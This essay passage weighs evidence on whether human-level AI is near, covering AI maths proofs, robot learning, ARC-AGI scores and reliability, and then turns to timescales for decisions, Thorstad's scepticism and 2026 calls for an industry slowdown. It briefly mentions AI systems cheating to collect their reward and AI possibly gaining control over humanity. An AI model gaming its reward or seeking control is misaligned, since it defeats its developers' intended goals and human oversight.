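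A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the Navier-Stokes result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. A sceptic could accept the comparison and treat research mathematics like chess. Four of the five results above refute a conjecture or show something going wrong, which might suggest that AI is mainly good at searching for strange objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fit that pattern, because it had to rule out every exception.

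It also counts against the version of the missing-ideas view which says that AI can only recombine what people have already written. If recombination is enough to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1859, it is enough for much of what people call insight. The more modest versions, which say that AI lacks abilities other than reasoning, are consistent with these results.

### Learning on the job

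The results in mathematics show how far a system may get without changing its weights as it works. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI began work on the prize problems on 1 September, a week before it announced the Navier-Stokes result. If its agents worked in the usual way, they built on each other's findings through written notes. That is a great deal of progress for a week, but six months in a job is much longer, and written notes suit mathematics unusually well.

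*π0.7* (2026), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a more direct test. The company asked its robot model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Without help, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. When a person talked it through each step, it did much better. After several such sessions, engineers used the spoken instructions to train the part of the system that plans, and the robot then did the task with no coaching. The robot learned from experience on the job, but people decided what it should learn and ran the training.

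The main evidence that present AI lacks something comes from the launch of ARC-AGI-3, where models had to learn a game by playing it and scored below 1%. The scoring is severe, since a model that takes many more actions than a person to finish a game gets little credit. But critics say that models lack exactly this ability to learn efficiently from their own actions.

A fair test would place an AI in a firm for six months and measure how its error rate changes on work specific to that firm. If its errors fell about as fast as a new employee's, without engineers retraining the model, then notes or some modest extension of them would be enough for learning on the job. If the AI made the same mistakes in the sixth month as in the first, while newer models improved only at tasks their developers had trained them on, the critics would have a strong case.

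### Learning from few examples

ARC-AGI is the strongest evidence that AI can learn from few examples, since each puzzle gives only a handful. But OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, so the model had already seen hundreds of similar ones. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared, models that did well on the first version scored below 10%, which suggests that much of their skill was specific to the older puzzles. Scores reached 84.6% within a year, so the weakness was not permanent, but it is unclear whether the newer models learn more efficiently or were trained on more puzzles of this kind.

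A fair comparison between robots and people would measure how much practice each needs to learn a new skill once it has background experience. Robots appear to need far more experience because *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that trained on more than 100,000 hours of real movements, while LeCun's teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. But by the age of 18, the teenager has also had about 100,000 waking hours of experience, assuming 15 hours awake a day.

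The evidence from robots is mixed. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence used under nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, and that its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. The company also tested a newer model, π0.7, on folding laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, without any recordings of those arms folding laundry. The model succeeded about as often as human operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots and were also using those arms to fold laundry for the first time.

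That is a good result for transfer, but the company chose the task and the comparison. Independent researchers could learn more by inventing a skill after a model's release, then giving the model and some untrained people the same ten demonstrations. If models matched the people across many such skills, Chollet's measure of intelligence would no longer distinguish models from people. If models still needed hundreds of examples for each new skill, however large they were, scaling would not have fixed their main weakness.

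### Reliability

Robots have become very reliable at a few narrow jobs. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels* that a machine from the French company Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, working at 68% of a person's pace. Gobano says that much of this success comes from the robot detecting and correcting its own mistakes. Rivière and Denain describe a similar robot, from DYNA Robotics, that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help.

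Long and varied jobs are harder for robots. If each of the 61 actions in Figure's dishwasher film had a 99.5% chance of success, and the robot could not correct a mistake, it would complete the whole sequence 74% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.8% per action. Reliability also falls as objects become less uniform. Physical Intelligence's earlier model folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time, but harder items such as jeans only 75% of the time.

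The evidence from office work is similarly mixed. The share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help doubled between March and October 2026, but was still below half. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code has high error rates and too often leads to failures in service, citing outages at Amazon in March 2026. They add in a footnote that language models are very effective for programming if people carefully review the output. That fairly describes how companies use them, but a seed AI would have to do most of the reviewing itself.

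The gap between models' success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks is better evidence in this dispute than their average success rate. Averages will not settle it, because they rise whenever developers train on more kinds of task. If the gap narrows with each generation of models, more of the same work is supplying reliability. If success on familiar tasks approaches 100% while success on unfamiliar ones stays far behind, models are learning tasks one by one and lack something general.

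### Physical skill

The critics' predictions have held up best on physical skill. Marcus's forecast that household robots would mostly be demonstrations in 2026 was largely correct. DeGeurin reports that LG and Weave Robotics have put humanoid robots on sale, but only early adopters are likely to want them. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a cleaning service whose robots are remotely controlled by people a few miles away. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

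Robots' success rates vary widely between tasks. In simulated kitchens, the model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) closed a fridge in 96% of 50 attempts, loaded a dishwasher in 54% and packed identical lunches in 6%. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), which tests real robots, one model folded a towel in 11 of 15 attempts but never pressed a button the requested number of times. A system that uses only the present scene has no record of how many times it has pressed the button, so adding a memory of recent events may be enough to fix that failure.

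The central disagreement is whether robots need a new idea or only more data. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable collection of data on physical skills such as how hard to press a mop. The cleaning service in MarketWatch's account is cheap partly because the company uses customers' homes to collect such data. Several results favour the view that the shortage is of data. Rivière and Denain report that the Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained on many tasks with models trained on a single task, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The general model did at least as well on nearly all the tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, with its 100,000 hours of data, raised the best average on a set of simulated kitchen tasks by 10.8 percentage points, to 57.4%, and gained most on combinations of tasks that were not in its training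 data.

But Rivière and Denain found that robots seldom showed they could cope with new objects and places, and consider this the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence itself claims only "first signs" of combining old skills to do new tasks.

Developers will soon have far more than 100,000 hours of recordings. If robots' success rate in unfamiliar kitchens keeps rising steadily with each tenfold increase in recordings, then what they mainly lacked was data. If it levels off well below the human rate, that will be good evidence for LeCun's view that robots need a different kind of world model.

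## What counts as a timescale that matters

How late human-level AI would have to arrive before people could ignore it depends on what they are deciding. Better tests may narrow down when it will arrive, but no test can determine that cut-off. Anyone who says the problem is too hard to solve "on a timescale that matters" therefore has to give a cut-off date and say which decision it is for.

When the AI researcher Oren Etzioni surveyed experts on when superintelligence would arrive, he chose 25 years as his cutoff and called it "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that people should not ignore a catastrophe just because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. They added that Etzioni's headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought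 superintelligent AI inevitable. People can also have reason to care about a future they can't forecast. Parents, for example, pay for their children's education even though they can't foresee the job market of 2050.

### Cut-off dates for different decisions

Suppose somebody is sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2060. Whether that is soon enough to matter varies with the decision.

| Decision in 2026 | How long its effects last | Would human-level AI in 2060 matter? |
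|---|---|---|
| A 25-year-old chooses a research career | About 40 years | Yes, for the last few years |
| A legislature passes a law on AI | Until a later legislature changes it | Little, unless the law is hard to change |
| A city plans a railway that will open in 2040 | Into the next century | Yes, for most of the railway's life |
| A foundation decides how much to do for later generations | Centuries | Yes, and so would AI in 2260 |

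The harder a decision is to reverse, the later its cut-off date should be. A researcher can change fields and a legislature can amend a law, but a railway is hard to move. Chalmers's "within centuries" is a suitable cut-off only for the last row of the table.

With laws, the greater danger is that AI arrives before they are in place. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a law takes five years to draft and pass, legislators who want it in force by 2035 have to start by 2030, even if no one can tell then how close human-level AI is.

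### Aliens, an asteroid and Mars

In an example from Russell that Yudkowsky repeats in his fire-alarm essay, astronomers spot a spaceship and know that aliens will land in thirty years. People would start thinking that same day about what to do. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who preferred to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when, and that someone without one is probably procrastinating.

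In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell argues that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution will take, which nobody can say in advance, as well as on when the problem will arrive. He gives the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, which nobody would wait until 2068 to work on.

Russell was answering Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain. Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to the Future of Life Institute, he later changed his example from Mars to the more distant Alpha Centauri.

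Russell replied that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting huge resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, eat or drink there.

That correction is fair, but it doesn't answer all of Ng's argument. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng says that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that it is so distant that "I don't know how to productively work on that". By February 2026 he expected human-level AI in decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. Decades are much closer than thousands of years, but his second claim could be true even if the first is false, because knowing that the problem is closer doesn't help someone who has no idea what to work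 on.

Russell's examples also make early work look easier than it may be. People who know an asteroid's path can calculate how hard to push it, but in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system the first human-level AI would be, and nobody knows for certain now. Ng and Russell therefore disagree mainly about whether people can do useful work before they know what they are preparing for, and how long the work will take.

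Some early work on AI safety has lasted, though lasting solutions are harder to find than lasting problems. In 2016, before the transformer existed, Amodei and five colleagues published a list of research problems in AI safety. One was how to stop a system from collecting its reward by cheating. The list didn't solve that problem, and developers still face it.

### If preparation takes 15 years

Suppose preparing for human-level AI takes 15 years, no clear signs of it have appeared yet, and it has a 20% chance of arriving within the next 15 years. If it does arrive by then, any signs that appear from now on will leave too little time to prepare. Anyone who waits for clear signs before preparing therefore has at least a 20% chance of being too late.

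Someone who starts today won't finish in those cases either, but will have done much more than someone who waits for clear signs. If human-level AI arrives in 12 years and the signs appear in 10, the person who starts today will have done 12 years of the work rather than two.

In the other four cases, starting today is early enough, but waiting for signs works only if they come at least 15 years ahead. If they come five years ahead, anyone who waits will finish ten years late. The warning time therefore matters as much as the 20%. If Yudkowsky is right that no sign will be clear before AGI itself, anyone who waits for one will be late.

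The next table shows how the chance of finishing too late, even if work starts today, depends on the other two numbers. It assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives.

| Time preparation takes | If the chance of AI within 15 years is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| 15 years | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 30 years | 10% | 36% | 75% |

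People who expect preparation to take five years, and clear signs of human-level AI to appear ten years before it arrives, can reasonably wait. Someone who agrees with them about when it will arrive, but thinks preparation takes thirty years, should already have started.

Whether starting early is worth the money is a further question. Let q be the chance that waiting would leave people late, u the chance that early work turns out to be useful, and L the harm that useful early work would then prevent. Starting now is worth an extra cost C if

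C < q × u × L

If q is 20% and u is 10%, the harm prevented has to be more than 50 times the cost. If only 1% of early work is useful, it has to be more than 500 times the cost. Ng doubts that early work can be productive, which means he thinks u is close to zero. If he is right, a large q makes little difference.

### The case for waiting

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives reasons to think u is low when AI is far off. Safety work on today's systems may be largely irrelevant to later ones, just as safety methods for the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s might be of little use for neural networks. Later generations will also know more and have more money, and if all goes well they will have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty.

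This argument is strong if human-level AI is a century away. If it is ten years away, the people who would do the work later are mostly the same people who could do it now, and they will be only slightly richer. The argument also applies better to engineering than to laws and treaties. A treaty that lets countries inspect each other's data centres may take many years to negotiate, and its usefulness depends less on how the AI inside them works.

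Critics also worry that a small enough probability, multiplied by a large enough disaster, can justify anything. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026). With 8 billion people alive, that is an average of 800 deaths per century, fewer than road accidents cause every day. But if extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, the same chance means an average loss of a billion lives, which outweighs almost any ordinary cause. Anybody who can imagine a big enough disaster could use the same argument to demand money.

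The usual answer is that the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny. Estimates that human-level AI will arrive within ten years run from about 1% to well over 50%, and people insure their houses against less likely fires. However, these are probabilities of arrival, not of harm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives in time to matter, a 5% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and a 1% chance that a particular project would prevent the catastrophe. The chance that the project prevents a catastrophe is then one in 10,000. The 5% and 1% are guesses, and a sceptic who changed the 1% to 0.001% would get one in 10 million.

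So the small-probabilities objection has some force against particular projects, even when human-level AI is quite likely to arrive soon. It has much less force against finding out which projects would help, because that takes few resources and could replace the guesses with evidence. It also doesn't support the claim that AI is too hard to build, because that claim requires the first figure to be tiny, not the last.

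### Thorstad on the evidence for an intelligence explosion

Money spent on AI risk could have gone to other causes, some of which, such as preventing malaria, have far better evidence behind them. In the 2022 working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad called the case for an intelligence explosion "surprisingly thin" and wrote that the idea had contributed to a large shift of charitable giving away from global health and development. The published version omits "surprisingly thin" and no longer calls the shift large, but it still concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in an explosion.

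Thorstad's main objection is that reaching what Chalmers calls AI++ would require improvement to stay very fast for a long time. He regards the claim that it would as extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence, and like Naam he expects the research to get harder as it goes on. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but their research became 18 times less productive.

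Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, so he doesn't need to assume that nobody can build a seed AI. If he is right, an intelligence explosion is unlikely even if somebody builds a seed AI soon.

One reply is that AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. In his working paper, Thorstad allows that research can still go "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge" before its growing difficulty becomes a severe problem. Systems that are modestly beyond human level, and that companies can copy by the million, might cause great harm. Thorstad welcomes arguments for AI risk that don't rely on an explosion, but says their supporters have more to prove. They have to show how such systems could gain control without a sudden leap in ability, how they could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and why anyone should act now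 if the threat is distant. The forecasts of 2026 make the last question easier to answer, but don't help answer the first two.

A second reply is that spending doesn't require substantial confidence. A government that thinks a flood has a 5% chance can sensibly pay for a flood wall. This justifies some spending, but it doesn't show that the next dollar does more good in AI safety than in malaria prevention. Thorstad's criticism is most persuasive on that comparison, because nobody can yet count the deaths that AI safety research prevents, as donors can for mosquito nets.

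### Choosing not to build it

Even if nobody builds human-level AI by 2040, it doesn't follow that nobody could have, because people may decide not to build it. Chalmers divided defeaters, which could prevent an intelligence explosion, into situational ones, such as wars and shortages, and motivational ones, in which people lack the desire to create more intelligent systems or actively prevent others from doing so. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. He mentioned legal, financial and military means of prevention, but doubted that these would necessarily work forever.

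In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

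Some of the signatories soon went further. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), but Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed the idea. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #185* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright.

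None of these people thinks human-level AI is too hard to build. They want to slow down because they expect AI companies to succeed. Someone who says that human-level AI is far off because governments will stop it is therefore making a political forecast, and no longer arguing that the problem is too hard.

The forecast is uncertain. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that everyone slowed down, but they all keep going because one that slowed down alone would fall behind. Governments face the same difficulty with each other, and an expert told CNA for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

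A ban would also need enforcement. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November, the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". The surveillance needed depends partly on how hard human-level AI is to build. If building it takes a million chips and a power station, inspectors have only a few sites to watch, but if better methods reduce that to a few hundred chips, they have to watch thousands of companies and universities.

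If governments impose a long pause and human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the delay would be poor evidence that the sceptics were right about its difficulty, because nobody would have been trying at full speed. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause would leave its forecast untested.
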